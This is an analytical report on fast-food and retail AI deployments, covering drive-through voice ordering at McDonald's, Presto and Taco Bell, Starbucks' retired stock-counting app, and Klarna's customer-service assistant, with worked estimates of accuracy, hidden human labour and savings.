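Voice ordering software takes a driver's order through the speaker at a drive-through. When it gets stuck, a worker with a headset is usually a few metres away, and a mistake tends to result in a wrong order, not an injury as at Cruise. Even so, American fast-food chains have spent more than five years trying to make it work reliably. McDonald's removed one version from about 100 restaurants in 2024, and Taco Bell reconsidered where to use another in 2025. By late 2026, Taco Bell had expanded its system and McDonald's was preparing a national rollout with a different supplier.

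### What the software has to do

The software has to pick out the driver's speech, match it to the menu and enter the order in the restaurant's till. Unlike a text chatbot, which receives the customer's words as typed, it relies on a microphone that also picks up engines, passengers and sometimes the car in the next lane. Wendy's told 1851 Franchise that its system had the most trouble when a driver was still asking the children what they wanted, and that faults in the speaker or microphone often caused more difficulty than the AI did.

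In 2021 Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive of McDonald's, said that promotions, menus, dialects and weather differ across its roughly 14,000 American restaurants (Ruggless, 2021, *McDonald's tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area*). The software also needs to hand over requests it can't handle. One supplier, Hi Auto, designed its system to switch to an employee when a customer asks an unrelated question or wants something that isn't on the menu, according to Intel.

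Small error rates add up over an order. Suppose the software gets each item right 97% of the time and a family orders five items. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole order is right is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

so about one family in seven gets something wrong. To get 95% of five-item orders right, the software would need to be right on about 99% of items, which means making only a third as many mistakes.

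Errors probably cluster, because noise from a lorry can cause several in one order. The same number of mistakes would leave 97% of orders correct if they all fell in the same few orders, and 85% if no order contained more than one. Assuming that errors are independent therefore gives a result close to the worst case. However, a burger with no onions and extra cheese gives the software three things to get right, although it counts as one item at the till. Intouch Insight's *25th Annual Drive-Thru Study* (2025), which sent paid shoppers to restaurants, found that 62% of incorrect AI orders involved a customisation.

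### McDonald's and IBM

McDonald's bought Apprente, a voice technology company, in 2019. By June 2021 it was testing the software at about ten restaurants around Chicago. McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said the software was about 85% accurate and could take about four-fifths of orders, but he did not say whether he meant 85% of items or of orders. If he meant orders, and a typical order had five items, the software was getting just under 97% of items right.

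One obstacle was that crews tended to step in at the first question or pause, so the software finished too few orders. McDonald's had to train them to keep their hands "off the steering wheel". Bainbridge worried that operators would take over too late and out of practice, but these workers took over too early. This hindered the test, though it may have helped customers.

McDonald's sold the team behind the software to IBM later in 2021, and the two companies extended the test to about 100 restaurants. Restaurant Dive reported that in 2022 the brokerage BTIG put the software's accuracy in the low 80% range at 24 restaurants in Illinois. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before expanding further. If BTIG and Kempczinski were measuring the same thing, the software had not improved as the test grew.

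The 95% target was roughly what McDonald's needed to avoid making its service worse, even though people make mistakes too. Intouch found that customers at ordinary drive-throughs got the right food only 85% of the time in both 2021 and 2022, but its shoppers checked the food they received, so the figure includes kitchen errors. Assuming that a kitchen packs 92% of orders correctly, only about 75% of customers get what they asked for if the software records 82% of orders correctly. If it records 95% correctly, about 87% do, which matches Intouch's average for 2025.

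Customers filmed some of the failures. Pringle (2023), in *McDonald's new A.I. ordering system isn't going exactly to plan*, describes a customer who asked for water and a cup of ice cream while the software kept adding butter and ketchup. Another customer, Ren Adams, saw a Diet Coke from the next lane appear on the screen. When Adams objected, the software removed it and changed the order to nine sweet teas. In a third video, the software kept adding chicken nuggets while the customers laughed and asked it to stop, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. Busy drive-throughs ordinarily have a second lane, so the Diet Coke mix-up is a good example of brittleness. The videos don't show how common such failures were, because people are unlikely to post videos of correct orders.

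In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July. It gave no public reason and declined to comment on accuracy. Unnamed people told CNBC that the software struggled with accents and dialects, while IBM maintained that it was fast and accurate in demanding conditions. Poor accuracy is the most likely explanation, but the best published accuracy figure was two years old by then.

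The case falls between a cancelled pilot and a withdrawal. McDonald's as a whole never depended on the system, which ran in less than 1% of its American restaurants. But some of those restaurants had used it to take customers' orders for more than two years, and Adams said that "no person" was taking orders.

McDonald's still expected to use voice ordering after ending its test with IBM. *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM*, in Nation's Restaurant News, quotes a company statement saying the work with IBM had given it confidence that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants' future". McDonald's planned to choose a long-term approach by the end of 2024 and had already signed a wider technology deal with Google. IBM was in talks with other restaurant chains.

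### Presto's human order takers

BTIG's 2022 report compared McDonald's figures with those of Presto Automation, a Californian company that sold voice ordering to restaurants. Presto claimed that its system was 95% accurate and saved a restaurant about nine hours of labour a day. By these figures, McDonald's appeared to have fallen well behind.

The comparison was misleading. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, issued an order titled *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). According to the order, every Presto system in commercial use until September 2022 ran on Hi Auto's technology. Presto's executives knew that human agents supported Hi Auto's system but did not know how much, and Presto had not checked the performance figures Hi Auto supplied.

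Presto then introduced its own version, in which a person entered every order. The software transcribed the driver's speech and displayed the text to a worker in the Philippines, India or another off-site location. The worker typed the order into the restaurant's system, and the software read a confirmation back to the driver. Presto began piloting a more advanced version in June 2023, but people still entered about 70% of its orders.

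Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors in five registration statements that its product eliminated "human order taking". In a January 2023 presentation, it reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. A worker in Manila could type a driver's entire order, and Presto would record no intervention.

One Presto executive warned in October 2022 that the term "automation rate" would suggest to customers that nobody was supervising. Another objected in January 2023 that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95% when the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

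Presto corrected its public filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November 2023 it disclosed that more than 70% of orders needed a human agent. A month later it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that most of the others needed an agent for every order. It also lowered its reported average non-intervention rate to 85%, which meant that restaurant staff stepped in on about 15% of orders, in addition to the work done by agents abroad.

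Presto's drive-through voice ordering is the clearest case on record of hidden human workload. Presto's figures suggested that people reviewed under 5% of orders (the review rate, r, in the saving per task), but at most restaurants they reviewed every order. Amazon's cashierless checkout is a much less clear case, because nobody has published how many reviews decided a customer's bill.

A restaurant could still have gained from the service by saving the staff hours it had spent taking orders over the headset. One overseas worker could take orders for several restaurants in turn, probably for a lower wage than an American employee. But Presto was paying the overseas workers, so a restaurant's savings were little evidence of whether Presto could afford to keep providing the service at that price.

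The SEC found that Presto had broken securities law and ordered it not to do so again. It imposed no fine, taking Presto's financial condition into account. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in its shares in August 2024, and that December a group of investors bought its assets. The new company, Presto Phoenix, kept the staff, the customers and the voice product and received $18 million in new capital, according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025).

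### Taco Bell after 500 restaurants

Taco Bell announced a large expansion of voice ordering about a month after McDonald's ended its test (Fortune, 2024). By August 2025 it had installed the software at more than 500 restaurants and used it to process about two million orders.

That month Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the results were mixed. Some customers complained about glitches or felt uncomfortable with the system, and others played tricks on it, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. In one video, a man ordered a soda and the software kept asking what he wanted to drink. In the most famous video, a customer appeared to crash the system by asking for 18,000 cups of water, according to eWeek's *Taco Bell Scales Back AI Plans as Drive-Through Tech Faces Problems*.

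The soda video shows another ordinary failure, but the order for water was deliberate misuse. Most customers want the software to get their order right and will repeat themselves to help it, while a prankster looks for the request most likely to make it fail. A trial with cooperative customers can therefore measure the ordinary error rate well but reveal little about misuse.

Misuse can also spread. A trick that fools one cashier may not fool another, but one that works on the software at one Taco Bell will probably work at hundreds of others, and customers can learn it from a video. The company can fix a particular trick just as widely, for example by limiting the number of drinks in an order. However, an employee can refuse an order for 18,000 cups of water without a rule, while each software fix only covers a request that somebody has already thought of.

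Taco Bell had more reason to rethink voice AI than one prank order for water, although Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot* suggests that the order prompted the change. No restaurant was going to pour the water, so the prank directly caused only a short delay and some embarrassment. Mathews was also dealing with complaints from ordinary customers.

Taco Bell responded by considering which tasks suited the software and which needed people, and it advised its restaurants to monitor the system closely and use staff at busy times, according to Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025). Any restaurants that switched the software off at rush hour partially withdrew it.

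Restaurants have a good reason to use people to take orders at busy times. Intouch found in 2025 that visits took an average of 85 seconds longer when customers had to repeat their order, though repetition may not cause the whole delay, since complicated orders are both slower and more likely to need repeating. If eight cars are waiting behind, an 85-second delay adds more than 11 minutes to their drivers' combined wait. But a restaurant also most needs an extra worker for other tasks during the rush, and if it uses the software only in quiet hours, it spreads the upkeep costs over fewer orders.

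Less than a year later, Taco Bell was using voice ordering at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states and had extended its agreement with the supplier, Omilia (Revell, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, 2026). Omilia says that ordering is at least as fast as with a person and that restaurants using the software keep their staff longer (FER, *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*, 2026). The second claim is plausible because taking orders over a headset is tiring, but the restaurants that adopted the software first may simply have been better run.

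### The second attempt at McDonald's, and its rivals in 2026

In June 2021 Kempczinski predicted that drive-throughs would have voice ordering within five years. In June 2026 McDonald's was testing a new system, built with Google and nicknamed Archy, at five restaurants. A franchise owner wrote that the system completed 90% of orders without passing them to a person, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026).

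In September, McDonald's announced that it would start installing the wider system, ArchIQ, across its American restaurants in 2027. The company says the voice agent is more than 90% accurate and will free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). That is about seven hours a day, less than Presto claimed in 2022.

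"More than 90%" could still be less than the 95% that McDonald's wanted from IBM. McDonald's may be measuring something else, or it may expect to catch more of the errors. ArchIQ weighs each bag before handing it over, which should reveal a missing burger. But if the software records a cheeseburger when the customer asked for a hamburger, the bag will match the wrong order, and only the customer can catch the mistake, by checking the screen.

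Other chains have also expanded voice ordering. Restaurant Business' *Wendy's is expanding its drive-thru AI test* reported that Wendy's had the technology at more than 100 restaurants in early 2025 and planned to reach 500 by the end of that year. The chain was still using it in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reported in December that Checkers & Rally's handles 1.1 million AI orders a month and has halved the share that need help from its crew since January. However, an industry survey published in February 2026 found that only 6% of restaurants used AI to take customers' orders, according to Restaurant Dive.

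The best outside evidence of improvement comes from Intouch Insight's shoppers, who made 120 visits to restaurants with voice ordering in each of the past two summers. In 2025 the software took part in about 93% of orders and handed 23% of those to an employee. In 2026 it took part in 92 orders and handed over 15, or 16%, according to Intouch's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026). PYMNTS, citing QSR Magazine, gives a much lower completion rate of 40% for the same three chains, but Intouch's published counts are easier to check.

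Order accuracy at these restaurants rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. In 120 visits, that is 109 correct orders instead of 99, so luck could explain part of the gain. The 109 also seem to include visits in which the software took none of the order, because no whole number of correct orders out of the other 92 gives 90.8%. The software's apparent speed advantage has disappeared. In 2025 Intouch found that service at AI restaurants was 22 seconds faster than the average for 13 chains. In 2026 it compared total times within the same three chains, and the difference was one second.

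Handover rates also vary by chain. In an earlier set of Intouch visits, employees stepped in on 3% of orders at Bojangles, which uses Hi Auto, compared with 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase*. The article reads like an advertisement for Hi Auto, and with about 40 visits per chain, 3% is one order. Shoppers in their cars also can't tell whether someone in another country is typing in the order. Presto's non-intervention rate had the same limitation, so these figures measure how much work the software takes off the restaurant's crew but not how much people do in total.

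Customers' views are just as unclear. About 80% of consumers surveyed by the research firm Metrigy preferred a human order taker (Hong, 2026, *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*). Yet 94% of Intouch's shoppers were satisfied with their visits to restaurants using voice ordering in 2026. People may prefer a human order taker and still be satisfied with a machine that gets their order right. Intouch's shoppers were also paid to complete the order, so they could not drive off in annoyance as some customers in the McDonald's videos did.

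Chick-fil-A has ruled out automated voice ordering. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says people will keep taking its drive-through orders (Betz, 2026, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*). Of the 13 chains Intouch visited in 2026, Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-throughs, at just over seven minutes, but 98% of its customers were satisfied.

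## Starbucks' automated stock counting

Wrong stock counts are harder to catch than wrong drive-through orders, which customers can often see on the screen. A miscount may do no harm until a product runs out days later. Starbucks had this problem with Automated Counting, an app that counted milk, syrups and other drink ingredients in its North American coffee shops. The company announced the rollout in September 2025 (Cunningham, 2025, *Starbucks rolls out AI for inventory counting*, Reuters) and retired the app the following May.

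Starbucks wanted better stock counts because its shops kept running out of items. *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, a January 2026 Reuters investigation by Cunningham, reported that four chief executives in five years had blamed shortages for lost sales. The latest, Brian Niccol, made product availability a main measure of his plan to revive the company.

### How the tool worked

A worker held a tablet up to the shelves, and an app used its camera and lidar (laser ranging) to identify products, count them and flag any that were running low. The app's maker, NomadGo, designed it to run on the tablet itself, so it worked without a network connection. When announcing the deployment, NomadGo (2025) said that the app also displayed the results over the camera image so that the worker could check them immediately. Unlike Walmart's shelf-scanning robots, the tablet needed a person to carry it.

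Thousands of shops already had the app when Starbucks announced it, and the company planned to have it in more than 11,000 by the end of that month. *Starbucks Deploys AI and AR to Speed Inventory Counts* (Mira, 2025) reports that a count that took about an hour by hand now often took 10 to 15 minutes. Starbucks also said that shops were counting eight times as often. If both figures are right, staff spent more time counting than before, because eight counts would take 80 to 120 minutes. Most of the benefit therefore had to come from more up-to-date stock information, although Starbucks also promised staff less time in the backroom.

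The counts were meant to improve orders for new stock, but the link was not yet fully automatic. Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Starbucks Adds AI-Powered Automated Counting* said at launch that automated restock orders would come "soon". A separate Starbucks program, called automated ordering, predicted each shop's sales and recommended what to order. Employees told Reuters that it tended to recommend too little. Shortly before the autumn 2025 menu, at about the time Starbucks was automating the counting, Niccol scaled the ordering program back and gave shop managers more say over orders.

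### From a wrong count to an empty shelf

In a Reuters report published in late January, ten café workers and managers said the app frequently miscounted and mislabelled items, confusing similar kinds of milk or missing them altogether. Starbucks' own launch video showed the app failing to recognise a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting the bottles on either side.

The simplest way to restock a shop is to order the difference between what it should have and what it has. A shop that uses six cartons of oat milk a day and gets a delivery every three days might want 20 cartons after each delivery. If it has two left, it needs 18 more. But if the app mistakes five cartons of dairy milk for oat milk, it reports seven and the shop orders only 13. The shop then starts with 15 and runs out halfway through the third day. It also orders five cartons of dairy milk too many, which take up space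 in a small storeroom and may spoil. A manager who checked only the total number of cartons would miss the error, because the total is correct.

Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Shoreline, Washington, described this effect in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026). When the app overcounted a product, the shop received too little of it. Rogelberg paraphrases Addison as saying that undercounting also led to deliveries that were too small, which is odd because an undercount should normally bring too much. The paraphrase may be wrong, but an undercount could cause a later shortage if the software uses the counts to predict demand. If a shop appears to start the week with five fewer cartons than it has, it will appear to have used five fewer by the end, and the next forecast will be too low. Starbucks has not explained how its software handled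 this.

The oat milk runs out three days after the bad scan that caused the shortage, and by then there are many other possible explanations. Two former employees told Reuters that in early 2024 less than a third of truck deliveries to Starbucks' distribution centres were unloaded on time with everything in them. A manager with no oat milk therefore had good reason to blame a late delivery. The delay makes it hard to match a lost sale to a bad scan, and so to measure the loss from each error (L in the saving-per-task formula).

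Counting more often reduces random errors more than repeated ones. A second count on Tuesday will probably find a carton that a worker missed at random on Monday. But if the app can't tell two cartons apart, it will probably make the same mistake each time, so eight counts will be about as wrong as one.

### The work it added

Shops had to rearrange their storerooms to suit the app, which Addison said took a lot of time. Fox and colleagues had found the same kind of work at waste-handling sites. Staff then had to deal with the wrong counts. *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug* (Stone, 2026) gives the example of a barista who notices that the app has confused two milks, corrects the count and then checks everything else because the first result was wrong, so that the barista ends up doing the manual count as well as the scan.

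NomadGo advertised 99% accuracy without saying what the figure measured. Even if the app counted 99% of items correctly, staff could have seen mistakes often. The company said in January 2026 that its software had counted more than 186 million items in over 11,000 restaurants during 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Starbucks Scraps AI Inventory Tool After Counting Errors*. A 1% error rate would mean about 170 miscounted items per restaurant, and many restaurants used the app for only part of the year. The errors also seem to have clustered on products that look alike, so a shop with several kinds of milk would have had more errors than average.

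Addison said the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". This is one person's experience, and nobody has published figures that would confirm it. A decline is plausible because products move, packaging changes and new seasonal items arrive, so a storeroom gradually stops resembling the one that staff arranged for the app. Former employees told Reuters that Starbucks' many suppliers did not use standard packaging, and that this kept the company from automating its counts with cameras as other American chains do. Employees also said that Starbucks counts stock with cameras in China. If that is right, better software would have solved only part of the problem, because the rest lay in the American supply chain.

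Hand counts also contain errors, and NomadGo called them inaccurate when it launched the product. Neither Starbucks nor NomadGo has published an error rate for people counting the same shelves. A tired barista may well miscount a row of syrups, but is unlikely to mistake dairy milk for oat milk when the label is visible.

### Starbucks' reasons

Starbucks told staff in an internal newsletter on Monday 18 May 2026 that Automated Counting "will be retired" that day, Cunningham reported. Staff would count milk and drink ingredients by hand, as they already counted everything else. The company told Reuters that it wanted to "standardize how inventory is counted" and was working towards more frequent, daily deliveries, but did not mention accuracy.

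Both reasons make sense. The app covered only some products, so each shop had to maintain two ways of counting. But Starbucks could have standardised by extending the app to the rest of the stock, and presumably would have if the app had worked well. Its choice of the manual method suggests it had lost confidence in the app.

More frequent deliveries reduce the need for accurate counts. If the shop in the example got oat milk every day and still aimed for 20 cartons, it could overcount by five every time and never run out, because it would start each day with 15 and use six. Starbucks aimed to restock 90% of its American coffee shops daily, according to its investor day presentation (Starbucks (2026)). Daily deliveries are an expensive way to make up for bad counts, but they also help with late lorries and poor forecasts, which a counting app can't fix.

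Starbucks gave reporters a handful of internal comments from staff. One employee thanked the company for dropping the app and added that "the execution was proving difficult". Another preferred to rely on colleagues over what they called unreliable spatial recognition, according to Stone. Rogelberg writes that staff reported improved inventory processes in the comments, but in the only comment the article quotes, an employee praises the removal. Starbucks chose these comments, so they show little about what most staff thought. They are still informative because Starbucks attributed its decision to standardisation, yet gave reporters comments about how badly the app had worked.

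The company had earlier told Reuters that the app improved product availability, without saying by how much. In July 2026, two months after Starbucks retired the app, Niccol told investors that food availability was close to 99%, about ten points higher than a year before (Starbucks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)). He credited daily deliveries, better reporting and ordering guidance, and giving shops more responsibility. The app had counted drink ingredients rather than food, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether the app had helped or whether hand counts worked better.

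NomadGo's only public response was that it is "continuously learning from customer and user feedback". It did not answer Gizmodo's questions for *Starbucks Abandons Borked AI Inventory Tool That Couldn’t Count*. Its website had also listed a Taco Bell and KFC franchisee as a customer, so the technology may have stayed in use elsewhere.

A change of management could have made the decision easier. By January, Anand Varadarajan, who came from Amazon's grocery business, had succeeded Deb Hall Lefevre, the chief technology officer who promoted the app in September. But Niccol had stayed, and the rollout had been his initiative.

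### An "AI agent" that staff carried around

The app was a computer-vision tool, although Fortune's headline and the coffee news site Sprudge called it an AI agent. A barista decided when to count and where to point the tablet, and the app returned a number. It did not plan a series of actions or choose among tools. The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in* correctly states that it was not generative AI.

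Starbucks kept Green Dot Assist, a chatbot for baristas that is closer to an agent than the counting tool. It runs on OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft, according to Chain Store Age's *Starbucks reportedly stops using AI-based inventory counting app* (2026). It answers questions about recipes and broken equipment, and has been in all the company's North American coffee shops since November 2025. Cansler (2026) reported in *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan* that Starbucks also kept Smart Queue, which decides the order in which baristas make drinks, and plans to use AI to help them take drive-through orders. A barista who gets a strange recipe from the chatbot can ignore it, and a badly ordered queue delays a customer by a minute or two. In both cases, someone who can deal with the mistake sees it, whereas a wrong stock count goes into the next order for supplies.

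The case is relevant to AI agents only because an agent that orders stock would also depend on an accurate count. If the count is wrong, the supplier can deliver the wrong milk even when the agent does every later step correctly. The case provides no evidence about how often language models make such mistakes or whether they would notice them. A good agent might compare the count with recent sales and ask someone to check it, but ordinary software could do the same, and it is unclear whether Starbucks had software that did.

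### Why years of testing did not prevent this

Starbucks had been testing the app for years before Niccol took over in 2024, according to Cunningham. Neither company has published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed the errors or whether Starbucks knew about them and went ahead. The syrup bottle in the launch video suggests that at least some of the errors could have been noticed.

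The company may have been measuring the wrong thing. Its main published result from the first few thousand shops was the eightfold increase in counting. That increase shows that staff were using the app, but it would have been just as large if the app had confused the milks every time. To measure accuracy, someone has to recount the same shelf by hand straight after the scan, which is tedious and is the work the app was supposed to replace.

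Baristas were in the best position to notice the app's errors because they could compare its count with the shelf. Everyone further along saw only a number. But when baristas corrected a count, they also hid the app's mistake from head office, which received only the correct figure. Starbucks could have learned a lot from a simple log of how often staff changed the app's numbers, but it has not said whether it kept one. It retired the app almost four months after Reuters reported the workers' complaints.

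Starbucks was also under pressure to move quickly, because shortages were costing it sales. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that many retailers feel they have to announce AI projects before the projects can give a real return. He approved of Starbucks' decision to stop, and contrasted such projects with the clothing chain Zara, which spent years refining a system of radio tags. Each tag identifies its product, so the software doesn't have to recognise an item by its appearance, but the tags add a cost.

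Starbucks rolled out the system too quickly to run the easiest remaining test. If it had left a few thousand shops counting by hand until the new year, it could have compared how often those shops and the automated ones ran out of oat milk. That comparison would have captured late shortages as well as visible miscounts, without anyone having to trace a particular empty shelf to a particular scan.

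## AI customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Unlike Starbucks, which retired its counting app and told staff to count by hand, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank reversed decisions about staffing in 2025. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, had cut back on the people who answered its customers. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, had planned to do the same. Both then said they had misjudged it. Klarna kept its AI assistant and gave it more to do, and the bank's reversal covered 45 jobs rather than the voice bot that was to replace them. Many news reports nevertheless treated the reversals as a failure of the AI.

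### What Klarna's first-month figures measure

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). It also expected a profit gain of $40 million in 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

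Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained some of these figures in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna already had a tool that helped human agents work faster, but the new assistant dealt with customers and resolved their problems on its own, which makes it much closer to an AI agent than the Starbucks app was.

The 2.3 million figure counts all of the assistant's conversations, whether or not they solved the customer's problem. It would include conversations with customers who gave up on the assistant and asked for a person. The two-thirds figure is a share of chats, so it leaves out anyone who contacted Klarna another way.

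The 700 figure is an estimate of workload. Klarna employed no customer service agents and bought their time from outside suppliers. Siemiatkowski said the company had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The figure doesn't show how many agents lost their jobs, because a supplier could move them to another client. Klarna had laid off about 800 of its own staff in 2022, but none were customer service agents, and Siemiatkowski complained that people had conflated those layoffs with the reduced need for agents.

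The $40 million was a forecast of how much less Klarna would pay suppliers in 2024 than it had budgeted. When Siemiatkowski explained the figure, he did not mention subtracting the cost of building and running the assistant.

Klarna's accounts allow a partial check of the $40 million figure. Its customer service and operations costs, which the newsletter Fintech Takes took from the company's share prospectus, fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger fall came before the assistant launched, so something else was already reducing these costs. The $40 million figure could still be right, because Klarna's business was growing and the costs might have risen in 2024 without the assistant. Klarna also sold its checkout business in 2024, which may have reduced its service work.

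Klarna's comparisons of quality have a different weakness, which is that the assistant may have received easier questions than human agents did. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers got an answer in under two minutes instead of 11. But Siemiatkowski said customers could still choose a person, and those with awkward problems had more reason to do so. Easier questions should have made the assistant faster and more popular even if it was no better than a person at any given question. The drop in repeat inquiries is the most encouraging of the three results, although some customers may have stopped asking because they gave up.

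### Two-thirds of the chats, a quarter of the work

Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 of its 3,000 agents, or 23%. That is fewer than the 2,000 that the assistant's two-thirds share of chats might suggest.

The most likely reason is that the requests left for people were harder. Klarna's figures imply about 3.45 million chats in the month, of which people handled 1.15 million. If the 2,300 agents still needed handled only chats, each handled 500 that month. Klarna credited the assistant with one agent's work for every 3,300 or so chats. On these figures, a chat that went to a person took more than six times as much work as one that the assistant handled.

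The true ratio is probably smaller. The agents may have had other duties, and some of the 2.3 million conversations may have been new demand from customers who would never have waited to ask a person. The share of conversations that software handles is a poor guide to the share of staff it can replace, and Klarna evidently allowed for this in its estimate of 700.

An invented call centre shows how the error arises. Suppose it gets 1,000 requests a day, of which 700 are easy and take four minutes each, and 300 are hard and take 18. The total is

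(700 × 4) + (300 × 18) = 8,200 minutes

or an average of 8.2 minutes per request. Software then takes all the easy requests. A manager who multiplies 700 by the average of 8.2 minutes concludes that 70% of the work has gone. The software has actually removed 2,800 minutes, or 34%. If the centre had 100 staff and the manager let 70 go, the remaining 30 would face enough work for 66.

The saving shrinks further when the software fails. Suppose it can't handle 15% of the easy requests, so they go back to a person, and each now takes six minutes because the customer has to explain the problem again. That adds back 630 minutes of work and reduces the saving to 26%.

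A company can make the same mistake when it calculates the saving per task. For an automated request, h should be the cost of having a person handle an easy request. At 50 cents a minute, the average request in the example costs $4.10 and an easy one costs $2. If the software costs a total of $1 per request, a company using the average will record a saving of $3.10 per request but actually save $1.

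The remaining staff also have a different job. They handle the work that automation leaves over, as Bainbridge described, so they no longer get simple questions between angry customers. This work may require more experienced people on higher pay, which would further reduce the saving. Wilson (2026), in *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap*, describes a similar division of work at Klarna now, with AI doing the repeatable work and people taking complex or sensitive cases.

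### Klarna's change of course in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised the work, and that the result was "lower quality". He added that investing in the quality of human support was "the way of the future for us". The Star reported the remarks in *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

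Klarna's published figures did not show the decline. That same month, it reported that satisfaction had held steady since the assistant's launch, according to Customer Experience Dive. Both statements could be true, because an average can hide a decline among the hardest cases. If satisfaction rises from 4.2 to 4.4 out of five for two-thirds of requests and falls from 4.2 to 3.8 for the other third, the average is still 4.2. The customers in that last third may be the ones with a disputed payment or a missing refund, and a payments company especially needs to keep their trust.

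It is also unclear whether he meant the quality of the AI's service or that of the outsourced agents. He announced a pilot in which people would log in and work remotely, "in an Uber-type of setup". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna was still paying suppliers for. The new workers would therefore mainly replace other people, which suggests he was at least partly unhappy with cheap outsourced service.

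Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* reported that only two people had started work when he announced the pilot. Its headline also says that Klarna wanted some of the 700 back. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring these freelance agents, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. In September, The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring again, with over two dozen positions on its jobs portal. Even if all of these had been in customer service, they would have equalled about 1% of the agents Klarna still used after the launch.

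Siemiatkowski disputed the story that Klarna had abandoned its AI. He said in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* that the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million "errands" and that Klarna was giving it more work. Asked about the apparent contradiction at a London event in June, he replied that "two things can be true at the same time" (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*).

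The assistant's claimed workload grew. In June 2025, Klarna said it was doing the work of 800 full-time agents, according to Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025). In November, Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of 853 and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). If the $60 million covers the whole period since the launch, the saving is about $34 million a year, a little below Klarna's original forecast. If it covers a single year, the saving is 50% above the forecast.

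The monthly counts are harder to reconcile. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month but handled only about 1.3 million interactions a month in mid-2025, yet Klarna claimed it was doing the work of 800 agents, up from 700. If conversations and interactions are the same thing, each one replaced about twice as much human work as before. The assistant may have moved on to longer tasks. Klarna may also have started counting only requests that the assistant handled properly, which would be a better measure but would mean the two figures can't be compared.

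Klarna's figures for 2026 include less detail about the assistant, and the count of 853 agents appears to be the latest public one. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) credits "AI-enabled productivity gains" for helping to hold down costs, but doesn't separate customer service from the rest. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing for investors, has the most specific recent evidence. Customer service and operations cost $51 million in the last quarter of 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier, while the value of purchases through Klarna rose by 32%. The cost per $100 of purchases fell from about 16 cents to 13 cents. This is consistent with the assistant still doing a lot of work, although larger purchases would produce the same drop without any help from AI.

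Klarna also didn't bring people back onto its own payroll in large numbers. Klarna's *Interim report* (2026) gives an average of 2,588 full-time equivalent employees for the first half of 2026, a fifth fewer than a year earlier. That count may not include freelancers and suppliers' staff, so we can't tell from it how many people answer customers. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski told an audience that offering customers a human connection would remain "vital", but he also predicted that Klarna's workforce would fall below 2,000 by 2030, according to CX Foundation (2026). In November Klarna opened a waiting list for another assistant, which finds products and buys them for the customer, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

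Some outside observers still see 2025 as a retreat for Klarna. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that the company had "overpivoted" on AI. This fairly describes Siemiatkowski's rhetoric, since he had said in February 2025 that AI could already do every job that people do. It describes Klarna's use of the assistant less well, because the company never reported giving the assistant less work.

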